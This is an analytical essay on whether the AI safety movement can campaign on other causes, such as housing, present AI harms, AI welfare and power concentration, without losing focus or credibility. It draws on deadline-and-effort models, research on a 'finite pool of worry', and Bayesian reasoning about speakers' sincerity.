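# Whether AI Safety Can Take On a Second Cause Without Losing Focus and Credibility

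## The question and what counts as a second cause

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, policy organisations, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its urgency comes from existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. The usual fear is that superintelligence, meaning AI systems more intelligent than humans in all domains, might pursue goals that nobody chose and that nobody could by then correct.

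According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, two overlapping circles did much to build the field of AI safety. One formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the online forum LessWrong. The other formed around effective altruism, a movement that uses reason and evidence to try to do the most good, and the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, reports that people from such communities make up most AI safety advocates, though a growing number of newcomers have no tie to them. Many members work inside the companies that build AI, in government or at think tanks. Others have turned to protests and hunger strikes in the hope of winning broad public support, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes.

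Many of these people think they have only years left. *AI 2027*, a 2025 paper co-written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses how superintelligence could lead to extinction by the mid-2030s, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). The founder of Sapiens First, a new political group, writes in *A political movement will save us from extinction* that superintelligence is "extremely near" and that tests of AI systems have trouble keeping up with them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to a press account quoted in thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, members of Congress were soon asking the safety advocate Nate Soares how much time they had. These statements don't prove that the timetable is short,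 but they explain the mood in which the field argues about its priorities.

Somebody who believes all this may also care about housing, a war, or what chatbots do to teenagers. The question is whether they, or the organisations they work for, can campaign on those things too without making it harder to prevent the catastrophe.

### An astronomer who posts about zoning

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay that was on LessWrong by early July 2026, gives a strict answer. It opens with an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She goes on television, testifies before Congress, and founds and raises money for an Asteroid Deflection Institute. She also posts prolifically about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may well be right, but people who watch her begin to wonder how real the asteroid threat can be if she has attention left for zoning,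 and they start to treat the asteroid as one more political cause. The essay's argument depends only on people reasoning this way, whether or not they are right to.

The essay argues that AI safety should do the politics its central aims require "and not one take more". Those aims are that humanity does not die and does not end up fully disempowered. Regulating compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI systems), controlling exports, making very rich companies liable for damage and signing treaties with rivals are all political acts, and the essay argues that a movement that avoided them would write alignment papers that nobody reads. It therefore separates load-bearing politics, which the movement must do to reach its central aims, from hobby politics, which is everything else that members say in public. Load-bearing politics covers compute governance, licensing and treaties.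 The essay's examples of hobby politics include the Middle East, immigration, feminism and whether San Francisco should build more homes.

Each stray opinion from someone in AI safety makes the whole movement less credible to people who do not already agree. A researcher may enjoy an argument about immigration, but colleagues who never joined in share the loss of credibility. This explains why the essay's author asks for rules instead of leaving the matter to each person's judgement.

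The essay proposes three rules. Organisations should be formally nonpartisan, making no endorsements (except perhaps ones about AI safety) and taking no institutional positions on other subjects. The more public a person's safety role, the more they should keep their pet causes to themselves. The movement should also cultivate champions on both the left and the right because, according to the essay, a universal message did not keep climate change from becoming partisan.

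The word "must" matters because, taken literally, it makes necessity the test, and a position that merely helps would count as a hobby. The essay's examples are all easy to sort, since a treaty is plainly part of the mission and feminism plainly isn't. It discusses little about positions that are useful to the aim but not indispensable, which are the subject of most current disputes.

### Kinds of cause and levels of commitment

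A second cause is any aim that a person, organisation or movement publicly promotes in addition to its first. This definition covers three rather different things.

A second cause can be politics unrelated to AI, as zoning is unrelated to astronomy. It can also be harm that AI already does or soon will, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, lost jobs and damage to children. Campaigners on these harms and on existential risk have seemed at odds for years. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call the conflict "apparent" and trace how media coverage and open letters made it more prominent. Other causes exist only because AI does. If AI systems can be harmed or benefited, somebody may have to look after their interests, a cause called AI welfare. If AI makes it possible for a few people to rule everyone else, somebody may have to prevent that.

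The asteroid story fits unrelated politics well and the other two badly. If an astronomer also warned about smaller rocks already landing on towns, listeners might think she had her priorities wrong, but they would be unlikely to conclude that she did not believe in the big one. So the story alone does not support an argument against campaigning on deepfakes. In the discussion under the essay, someone who appears to be the author starts to add to the argument, calling deepfakes "nasty" but drawing a large distinction between what might end the world and what society will have to deal with and survive. That distinction is a reason to rank the two problems, but it does not show that working on the smaller one makes concern about the larger one any less credible.

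Causes also enter at different levels, which require different degrees of commitment. At the lowest level, one person makes a remark and can stop there. An organisation that takes up a cause hires staff for it and tells donors about it. ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, declined to add another cause. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) recalls advice to focus on "current issues" instead, and answers that the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year and won the support of 112. This is good evidence that a narrow programme can win lawmakers' support in Britain, but it doesn't show that a wider one would have won less, since nobody ran the comparison.

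A coalition takes on a cause when its members write it into their joint demands. The field as a whole takes on a cause when funders pay for it, conferences accept papers about it and newcomers learn it as part of the subject. The field's agenda may have been broad for some time. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, of which only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. Many of those papers concern ordinary engineering and cybersecurity, though, and probably not all of their writers would consider themselves part of a movement against catastrophe.

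The essay criticises the social-media accounts of leading safety figures, and proposes a norm for individuals and a posture for organisations. Its argument is therefore mainly about unrelated politics, and about what individuals say and organisations endorse. Someone could accept that argument and still favour a joint campaign with a children's charity or a research programme on AI welfare, or could oppose both while thinking a safety researcher's tweets about housing are harmless.

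### Allies, messages and demands

Three other moves look like adding a cause but are not. The most common is accepting an ally. In 2025 an alliance formed against a proposed moratorium that would have stopped American states from regulating AI. Leicht, in *The flood*, calls the alliance "almost impossibly broad". It includes child safety groups, labour unions, and people who in 2016 would have been at the Democratic convention or on the editorial board of the right-wing site Breitbart. To join, a safety organisation had to oppose the moratorium, but it did not have to promote anyone else's programme. The drawback Leicht identifies is that such an alliance blocks things well but has little substantive consensus and is hard to turn towards a new purpose.

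A change of message alters the words or their order but keeps the same aim. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues for such a change in how to open a conversation with people outside the field. A campaigner who tells conservatives that superintelligence would undermine the dignity of work, and tells liberals that it would widen inequality, is choosing which consequence to mention, not taking up employment policy or redistribution. The distinction between a new message and a second cause becomes less clear if the audience then expects the campaigner to do something about jobs.

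A new demand is a new means to the same end. An organisation that has asked for a treaty and now also asks for licensing still has a single cause. A second cause changes what the organisation would count as success. If it would carry on once superintelligence was safely under control because jobs were still vanishing, it has a second cause, regardless of how it describes itself.

Whether a second cause hurts the first depends partly on how the two interact. They are complements if work on one makes work on the other more effective, and substitutes if it makes the other less effective. Suppose ten hours of lobbying win over two lawmakers on superintelligence. If the same ten hours win over three once the lobbyist's organisation also campaigns on child safety, the causes are complements. If they win over only one, the causes are substitutes. Even a complementary cause can hurt the first by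 taking time from it. If child safety takes up five of the ten hours, the remaining five, at the better rate, win over one and a half lawmakers on superintelligence, fewer than the original two.

Both claims have defenders. Texas Public Radio reports that some people in the AI ethics camp, which concentrates on present harms, say talk of a hypothetical superintelligence distracts from damage happening now. They treat the two causes as substitutes, but with existential risk as the distraction, which is the reverse of the worry inside the safety field. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* leans towards treating them as complements. It argues that protests against a future superintelligence "can only rally so many people" and that the safety community sounded the alarm before it had built a coalition with broad appeal. Both claims are about how audiences react, and each could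 be true of a different audience.

### Hard cases

Chip export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips to countries such as China, are a clear case of load-bearing politics if the danger is that too many actors can train powerful systems, since the chips are a bottleneck. The essay lists export controls among the demands the movement cannot avoid making. The case is less clear if the danger is a race between two powers, because cutting off one of them might intensify the race or prevent the treaty that could end it. The former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the same Washington conference in September 2026 to demand restrictions on AI, but Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI technology, while Sanders wanted a treaty with it. Taking a side also carries risk. In *The devil you know*, Leicht describes export controls as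 a fight that the tech right, the deregulatory technology wing of Trump's coalition, picks because its opponents in the national security community are weak and out of favour. Showing that an issue is load-bearing establishes that the field needs a position on it, but choosing that position requires a separate argument.

Whether a moratorium on new data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, counts as a second cause depends on the reason for it. A moratorium meant to slow the growth of computing power would serve the first cause, though a local ban may only move the building to the next county. If the aim is to protect a town's water or electricity bills, it is a campaign about a present harm. The distinction has some practical importance. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* says that about half a percent of Americans name AI or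 advancing technology as the most important issue in Gallup's polls, and guesses that most of them have something like a local data centre in mind. Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about AI catastrophe, says in the notes to *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* that he is sceptical of data-centre protests. His guests, the Republican campaigners Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, defend the protests as coalition-building that leads to regulation of superintelligence. Their defence could hold even if the protests stopped no buildings. They treat the protests as a complement to the first cause, which places their argument in the gap the essay leaves between what a movement must do and what might help it.

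A speech on housing ought to be an easy case, but housing could conceivably be connected to existential risk or global health. A short post by tylermjohn on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes that one or two people look into where deregulation would remove a bottleneck to progress on either, and its list of candidates includes "maybe housing". The post also warns that an issue may become polarised, and suggests passing one-page briefs among experts before anyone takes the ideas to government. Even if the connection were real, it would justify quiet work on a particular rule but not a public speech, which would use up credibility and change housing policy very little, if at all.

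In each case, whether something counted as a second cause depended on a theory of where the danger comes from, and the field has no single theory. *We are fighting a shared battle* locates the danger in very few companies. On that view, curbing corporate power is nearly the whole task, and what sounds like left-wing economics is essential to it. *AI as Normal Technology*, written from outside the field, rejects the arguments for existential risk and treats AI as an amplifier of existing dangers. If that is right, preparing for pandemics and hardening computer networks become central, and a treaty on superintelligence is no longer part of the task.

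The strongest example comes from a LessWrong commenter on the essay, who agrees that AI will probably kill everyone but thinks the most likely route starts with an extreme imbalance of power between people. On this theory, AI makes a dictatorship possible, which then turns into something worse. If so, wariness about concentrated power is part of AI safety's core mission rather than a second cause. Some of the essay's own model demands would also backfire, because laws and treaties that restrict AI to a powerful few would help bring about the catastrophe. The essay cannot dismiss this reply as a personal political interest, because one of its two central aims is to keep humanity from being fully disempowered, and such a dictatorship would disempower nearly everyone.

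This leaves the distinction usable but easy to stretch. Another commenter remarks that many people in AI safety see their various causes as the same thing, or as the "root cause" behind the rest, and an ingenious person can make that case for almost anything. A campaigner could guard against this by asking whether they would stop campaigning on a subject if they learned that it made no difference to existential risk. The test has to be about campaigning rather than belief, because the commenter who fears dictatorship would presumably still dislike dictators, but might well stop asking the safety movement to use its credibility to oppose them.

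## The argument from a deadline and limited attention

If a cause fails that test and really is a second cause, the simplest reason to drop it is lack of time. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* relies mostly on an argument about credibility, but the asteroid in its example also has an arrival date, and almost everything else the astronomer cares about is "downstream" of the asteroid missing the Earth.

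The argument has three premises. People have limited attention. The first cause has a deadline, after which further effort is useless. Other causes can either wait until after the deadline or will achieve nothing if the first cause fails. It follows that attention spent on another cause before the deadline is taken from the first cause when it matters most.

Supporters of the argument also assume, usually without saying so, that attention given to the second cause would otherwise have gone to the first, and that the second cause draws no attention to the first in return. A researcher who skips an evening of arguing about immigration might work on AI safety instead, or might watch television. How often the assumption holds depends on whether the attention in question is the working hours of people in the field, policymakers' agendas or public concern.

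### What ten units of effort are worth

An invented example shows how the premises fit together. Suppose the chance of preventing the catastrophe is 1 − e^(−h/50), where h is the number of units of effort the field puts in before the deadline. With no effort the chance is zero, and each further unit adds a little less than the one before. A field with 100 units has an 86.5% chance of success. If it moves 10 of them to a second cause, the chance falls to 83.5%.

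If the time available is halved, and total effort with it, the field has 50 units and a 63.2% chance. Moving a tenth of its effort, or 5 units, lowers the chance to 59.3%. That is a loss of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 3.0 before, even though the field diverted half as much effort. The loss is larger because early units are the most productive, so with less total effort, the units the field gives up would have raised the chance more.

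That pattern does not continue indefinitely, as the same sum shows for other totals.

| Total effort before the deadline | Chance using all of it | Chance using nine tenths of it | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98.2% | 97.3% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 86.5% | 83.5% | 3.0 |
| 50 | 63.2% | 59.3% | 3.9 |
| 25 | 39.3% | 36.2% | 3.1 |
| 12.5 | 22.1% | 20.1% | 2.0 |

The loss peaks at about 53 units and then shrinks, because a field with hardly any time left can't do much. The loss keeps growing as a share of the remaining chance, towards a tenth. But somebody who thinks the catastrophe is almost here would lose fewer percentage points to a second cause than somebody who thinks a few years remain.

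The answer reverses if the second cause brings in more effort than it uses. Suppose the field puts 10 of its 100 units into child safety, and the people it meets there contribute 20 new units to the first cause. The first cause then has 110 units, and the chance of success rises by 2.4 points to 88.9%. A shorter deadline also magnifies this gain. If the field has only 50 units, uses 5 on child safety and gets 10 back, it ends with 55 units, and its chance of success rises by 3.5 points to 66.7%.

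So the deadline makes the choice more important but doesn't determine which option is better. For any curve that slopes upwards, taking on the second cause improves the chance of success if it returns more effort than it takes, and reduces it if it returns less. When the return is uncertain, the shape of the curve matters too. If the 20 units might not arrive at all, the field with 100 units should take on the second cause only if it thinks they are at least 55% likely to arrive, because losing 10 units would lower its chance of success more than gaining 10 would raise it.

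The curve could also have the wrong shape. Passing a law or a treaty is closer to all or nothing, since a bill that falls ten votes short does not become a weaker law. Returns to effort may then be S-shaped, nearly flat at first, steep around some threshold and flat again above it. On one such curve, 1/(1 + e^(−(h−100)/10)), the chance of success reaches 50% at 100 units of effort. A field with 100 units that moves 10 of them elsewhere drops from 50% to 27%, a far heavier loss than before. A field with only 50 units has a 0.7% chance, and moving 5 of them away lowers it to 0.4%. The smaller field loses little by moving those units, and it would almost certainly fail even if it kept them. If the second cause somehow brought it 60 new units, it would have 105 and a 62% chance.

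On the first curve, a short deadline is a reason to spend every available hour on AI safety. On the S-shaped curve, it may be a reason to risk some of that time on winning allies, because a movement far below the threshold cannot reach it by concentrating harder. Much of the disagreement about a second cause could come from people assuming different curves.

### How close the deadline is

Each kind of effort has its own deadline, which is the last date on which it could still change the outcome, not the date of the catastrophe. Governments may need years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, so the deadline for starting one could pass long before anyone builds a superintelligence. An engineer inside an AI company might still be able to make a difference until the final week.

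Forecasts differ, partly because they are about different events. Early in 2025 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both said they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, within three years. Around the same time, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's median guess was that AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs in roughly six to eight years. These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and a catastrophe might come later or not at all.

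Having three years instead of six corresponds to the halving in the example. Somebody who thinks totals of 100 and 50 units are equally likely would expect to lose 3.4 points by diverting a tenth of either. Uncertainty about whether the deadline is three or six years away therefore does little to justify a second cause that brings nothing back to the field. Such a cause is much easier to justify if the field has decades.

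One commenter on the essay defends the posting habits of Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, who writes about climate change almost every day and about many other subjects too. The commenter thinks Stallman has done about as much on climate as he can, and that people who fight for decades to save the world should also help to make it worth living in. This is sensible advice for a fight that long, but much less so if the fight will last three years.

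Confident deadlines have also failed before. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, by the end of the century human life would be over, a much smaller population would have reverted to barbarism, or a single world government would hold a monopoly on the major weapons. None of this happened, and conventional forces, diplomacy and treaties went on mattering in the nuclear age. Russell's failed forecast is weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but somewhat better evidence that a technology which could end the world may bring a long dangerous period instead of one decisive moment. A long period contains many deadlines, and a movement that dropped every other relationship to meet the first would be poorly prepared for later ones.

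### Whether other causes can wait

In one sense, everything else does depend on survival, because zoning reform is wasted if the asteroid hits. But the asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting, so zoning reform keeps half of its expected value. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%, other causes keep 90% of theirs. The value of a second cause falls close to zero only for people who are almost certain of doom.

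Comparing how much is at stake makes a more persuasive argument. If the diverted effort would have raised humanity's chance of survival by three percentage points, hardly any zoning law could be worth losing that gain. This argument would be just as good if zoning had nothing to do with asteroids, but it is open to challenge because it depends on believing that the effort would have produced such a gain. Someone who thinks most current safety work accomplishes little can accept everything about the stakes and still spend their time on something with a more certain return.

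The claim that other causes can wait often rests on optimism about AI. On this view, if the transition goes well, a superintelligence will cure malaria and make factory farming obsolete, so working on them now is a poor use of scarce time. This is at least plausible for malaria, since no industry will use AI to keep the disease going. It is less plausible for factory farming, because the farms' owners will have AI too, and cheap laboratory-grown meat wouldn't by itself change what people want to eat or what the law allows.

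Even where AI eventually solves the problem, a cure in five years won't help a child who dies this year. The same reasoning also applies to AI safety, because more capable systems might do the research better, or might change companies and laws so much that today's plans no longer fit. Someone who uses this reasoning to postpone work on animal welfare needs to explain why they shouldn't also postpone their own work on AI safety.

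Whether a cause can wait therefore depends on whether its damage is reversible and whether later tools would help. Zoning reform can wait on both counts, since a city that builds too few homes this year can build more in ten years. Work to stop chatbots from talking teenagers into self-harm cannot wait. Neither can a fight over a state law that Congress is about to override, whether or not one thinks the law is important. The deadline argument, like the asteroid story, is a stronger reason to postpone unrelated politics than to postpone work on present harms.

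### Hours and agendas

The argument assumes a fixed supply of some resource, and working hours come closest to fitting that description. A lobbyist who spends Tuesday on deepfakes can't spend it on a treaty. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, acted on this logic in 2025. It judged that AGI by 2030 was plausible and shifted its active effort to helping people work on the transition. It left its older material on other subjects available, which is a sensible way to narrow because old articles take up very little staff time. A researcher's posts about housing, written at night, might not take up any working time. In that case, any harm would have to come from readers trusting the researcher less.

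Money for present harms and money for existential risk may not come from the same pool. Extinction risk received wide news coverage in the spring of 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in AI development and leading scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in its 2021 grant. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

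Grants take months to arrange, and nobody knows what these funders would have given in a quieter year. Still, they do not appear to have taken money from one cause to pay for the other. Where a single funder or team handles both causes, the causes do compete for its time.

Policymakers have less room for multiple causes in some formats than in others. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 had four roundtables on risks. Three dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said national governments and existing international processes were better places to address present harms. An executive order, by contrast, can be as long as its drafters like. President Biden's order on AI, issued the month before, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, despite months of publicity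 about extinction. Campaigners therefore have to compete for sessions at a summit, but may not have to compete for space in a long order.

Attention is most limited within a single meeting. If a campaigner describes five dangers in half an hour, the lawmaker may pick the least convincing one, argue with it and forget the rest. Superintelligence is also hard to picture. People tend to imagine a better version of the chatbot they already use, and discussing what today's chatbots do wrong reinforces that picture. These are good reasons to keep a briefing narrow, but the same organisation can still hold a briefing on something else the following week.

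The deadline also affects whose agenda matters. In the discussion under the essay, its apparent author points out that Republicans hold power until at least 2028. If a timetable like that of *AI 2027* is even remotely reasonable, the field can't wait for a government it likes better. A second cause that annoys the party in power then does the field more harm than it would on a longer timetable, when that party might be out of office before the field needs its votes.

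### Whether worry runs out

People may have a limited capacity for worry, so that more concern about one risk means less about others. Weber (2006) discusses this hypothesis, called the "finite pool of worry", in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*. Her main example is an experiment by Hansen and colleagues in which farmers in Argentina made planting decisions and rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, weather and climate, input prices, and crop prices. When the farmers then faced the same decisions with a forecast of a bad season, their worry about climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

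If worry about AI risks works the same way, each new alarm about deepfakes somewhat reduces concern about extinction. But a farmer's answers during a planting exercise are weak evidence for how worry works in general. The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test, because it gave whole countries something new to worry about within a few weeks.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, after three months of fairly strict lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. The fourth measure, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by an average of 0.10 on a five-point scale, which is a very small change. 55% chose climate change as the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose COVID-19.

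People did talk less about climate change during the pandemic. The share of British geolocated tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the six months from March 2020. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that sharing of climate links on Facebook in the United States fell by 80% that spring. Sharing recovered briefly in the autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, then fell again. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* reports that more COVID-19 cases and deaths were associated with fewer tweets about climate change, and interprets this as consistent with a finite pool of worry. But tweet counts measure attention, and people can stay worried about something they have stopped posting about.

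Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The study concludes that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes the evidence as mixed, citing work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

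*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier presentation of the project, used 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. It found that when COVID-19 received more attention, climate change and terrorism received less, while the economy and unemployment received more. The pandemic was destroying jobs, so news about one led to news about the other. A second cause might therefore take attention from the first if the two are unrelated, but bring it attention if people see a connection. If so, housing would compete with superintelligence for attention, while job losses from AI might not.

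None of this fully reassures somebody who runs a campaign, because a campaign needs people to act before the deadline, and people who tell a survey they are worried may still not telephone a senator. But few second causes draw as much attention as a pandemic. If COVID-19 barely moved Britons' beliefs about climate change, a campaign about deepfakes seems unlikely to move their beliefs about extinction from AI very far. Evensen and colleagues suggest, however, that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Extinction from AI is a newer fear, and may be easier to displace.

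Weber also describes how people who respond to a risk often take one protective step and then stop, even when several would be wise. This habit could do more damage than a shortage of worry. Radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray often stop looking for others. Argentine farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) or to buy crop insurance (−0.47). Storage may have made insurance less necessary for some of them, so the correlations don't prove that the farmers' worry had gone away. But if lawmakers share the habit, a law against deepfakes could leave them feeling that they have dealt with AI, and success on the second cause would then hurt the first.

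### Extinction headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran experiments to test the AI ethics camp's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They recruited 10,800 people through the survey platform Prolific, each for one of three preregistered studies, whose hypotheses they had recorded in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

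Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential threat. Another group read about immediate risks, another about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. In the first study, they asked participants what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they asked how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter if it happened. The third study included all of these questions.

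The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12. The rise in the third study was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, which was needed because the three studies had 69 hypotheses between them.

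One result was weak evidence of distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third study, which was larger, found a rise of 0.11 points, well within what chance would produce.

This is good evidence against a quick effect of headlines on opinion, but weaker evidence about attention. Participants rated each danger on its own scale, so they could rate every danger as alarming without having to choose between them, as a newspaper editor must when filling a front page. They also read five headlines once, and a year of coverage might have a different effect.

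The bigger problem for the safety field is that the experiments tested the opposite of its worry. The field fears that present harms will crowd out existential risk, but Hoes and Gilardi report how extinction headlines affect concern about present harms. The reverse effect need not be the same size. Participants rated existential outcomes as less likely than immediate ones, and the weaker concern may be easier to displace. Halting the development of superintelligence would also buy time to deal with bias and job losses, whereas a deepfake filter does nothing about superintelligence. Somebody who decides that deepfakes are the real problem with AI can therefore be satisfied with a remedy that leaves the larger danger in place. One group in the experiments read only about immediate risks, and the data are public, so a researcher could look for the reverse effect without recruiting new participants.

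Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, once accepted the distraction argument. When the study came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. He noted that the experiments tested the effect on individual opinions, not on the coalitions that influence policy, but he didn't think those coalitions had been distracted either. In his view, the safety and ethics camps had repeatedly benefited from each other since Biden's executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one observer's reading, but it carries some weight because he rejects the case for existential risk and had no obvious reason to flatter the people who make it.

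Attention data from 2023 mostly support him. After the burst of publicity about extinction that spring, Google searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and most of the best-known ethics organisations were higher than before, and advocates who work on present harms gained Twitter followers faster. But interest in AI was rising overall, so nearly anything related to it might have risen anyway. A simple statistical model that allows for this gives more mixed results. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations, those for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 and those for copyright fell by 0.3. For most of the other topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The model also assumes that no hidden event affected both sets of searches, which is hard to believe for a year with so much AI news.

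### Borrowing a constituency

A short deadline can also be an argument for taking on more causes. If the field has three years, it may not have time to build a mass movement out of people who have never thought about superintelligence. Unions, churches and parents' groups already have members, offices and access to lawmakers. Working with them could be much faster than building a new constituency, but they usually want help with their members' existing goals in return. Transformer describes hedged demands at protests against superintelligence, including one that the heads of AI companies promise to pause if everyone else does. People who fear for their jobs or their children might prefer to march for other demands.

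This objection is strongest if returns are S-shaped and the field is far below the threshold, like the field with 50 units and a 0.7% chance. Such a field needs a lot of new effort quickly, and only existing groups can supply it.

But the deadline applies to borrowed effort too. Allies take time to win over, have limited attention, and may want their own law passed first. If a field uses 5 of its 50 units to court a new ally, and the ally's 10 units arrive after the deadline, the field has only 45 units that count. Its chance on the first curve is then 59.3%, the same as if it had put the 5 units into zoning. A joint letter with a parents' group against a bill that comes to a vote next month could help in time, but taking up a union's wage campaign in the hope that its members will eventually care about superintelligence probably would not.

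## The argument from credibility

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that a researcher's late-night remarks about immigration reduce the movement's credibility, and it calls such remarks a "tax on the mission". This objection is separate from the argument from a deadline, which doesn't cover them.

Taking on a second cause could damage AI safety's credibility in four ways. Listeners may infer that the speaker does not really believe AI is an emergency, because somebody who did would hardly talk about anything else. They may see the warning about AI as part of a set of positions that they must accept or reject together, and reject it because they dislike the rest. They may trust the speaker's colleagues less, although the colleagues said nothing. Opponents may attack the weakest thing the speaker has said and ignore the warning.

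The two concerns call for different remedies. A speaker worried about looking distracted should post less about both chess and immigration, while one worried about the package deal can post freely about chess and might even gain from holding an opinion that listeners don't expect. The essay's asteroid story is about distraction, but most of its remarks on American politics concern the package deal, for which the evidence is much better.

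### What a stray remark reveals

Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind about a claim. It compares how often the evidence turns up when the claim is true with how often it turns up when the claim is false. If the two rates are close, the evidence is weak.

Suppose 200 people warn in public that AI may kill everyone, and a listener thinks 100 of them mean it and 100 are exaggerating for money or attention. Suppose also that 60 of the sincere speakers and 80 of the insincere ones post about unrelated politics, such as zoning, so 60 of the 140 who do are sincere. When the listener sees one of the speakers post about zoning, their confidence that the speaker is sincere should fall from 50% to 60/140, or 43%.

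If instead only 20 of the sincere speakers ever post about other politics, then 20 of the 100 people who do so are sincere, and the same post about zoning should reduce the listener's confidence to 20%. The argument from sincerity therefore depends on how rarely sincere speakers make such remarks.

*Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) used language models to classify the tweets of 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022, and found that 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of ordinary American Twitter users. Most of these academics presumably believe in their own research. The comparison with AI safety is imperfect, because some of the posts were about that research and few of the academics were warning that everyone might die. Listeners may expect more single-mindedness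 from someone who gives that warning, though a person who puts the risk from AI at 10% can be sincere and still care who wins a local election.

The rate among insincere speakers is harder to guess. Someone who invents an emergency to raise money has good reason to avoid other topics, and may post about zoning less often than an honest person who isn't thinking about the audience. If 60 of the sincere speakers and only 40 of the insincere ones post about zoning, such a post should raise the listener's confidence that the speaker is sincere to 60%.

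Listeners who have already made up their minds move less. Somebody who starts out 90% confident would drop to 87% at the original rates, and to 69% if sincere speakers rarely stray. A tenth post also does less damage than the first, because somebody who has posted about zoning once will very probably do it again. If every post were independent evidence, ten of them at the original rates would take a listener from 50% to about 5%. The essay's demand for "not one take more" makes most sense for people who have never posted about a second cause.

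Stray remarks don't necessarily reduce trust in the field as a whole. At the original rates, 60 of the 200 speakers never stray, and 40 of those are sincere, so a listener should be 67% confident that a speaker who sticks to the subject is sincere. Listeners who know the true rates will put less trust in speakers who stray and more in those who don't, but their average confidence across all 200 will still be 50%. The field as a whole loses trust if listeners exaggerate how much a stray remark reveals, or if the speakers who stray are the ones everybody hears.

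### Stallman and Thunberg

One commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* tests its argument against two activists. Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate campaigner, used to present climate change as close to an existential threat and made extreme changes to her own life to match. She now seems to have dropped the subject entirely, according to the commenter, who can't tell whether she changed her mind or lost interest. The commenter has no such doubt about Richard Stallman, even though he often posts about other subjects.

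This is one person's impression, and Thunberg has argued that her causes are connected. Still, the comparison suggests that listeners care less about how many subjects a speaker adds than about whether the speaker drops the original one. Sincere people often take up other subjects but seldom abandon an emergency, so abandoning one is stronger evidence of insincerity. The commenter is annoyed, though, when Stallman pursues petty disputes over terminology, which look like a distraction in a way that his posts on other serious problems don't.

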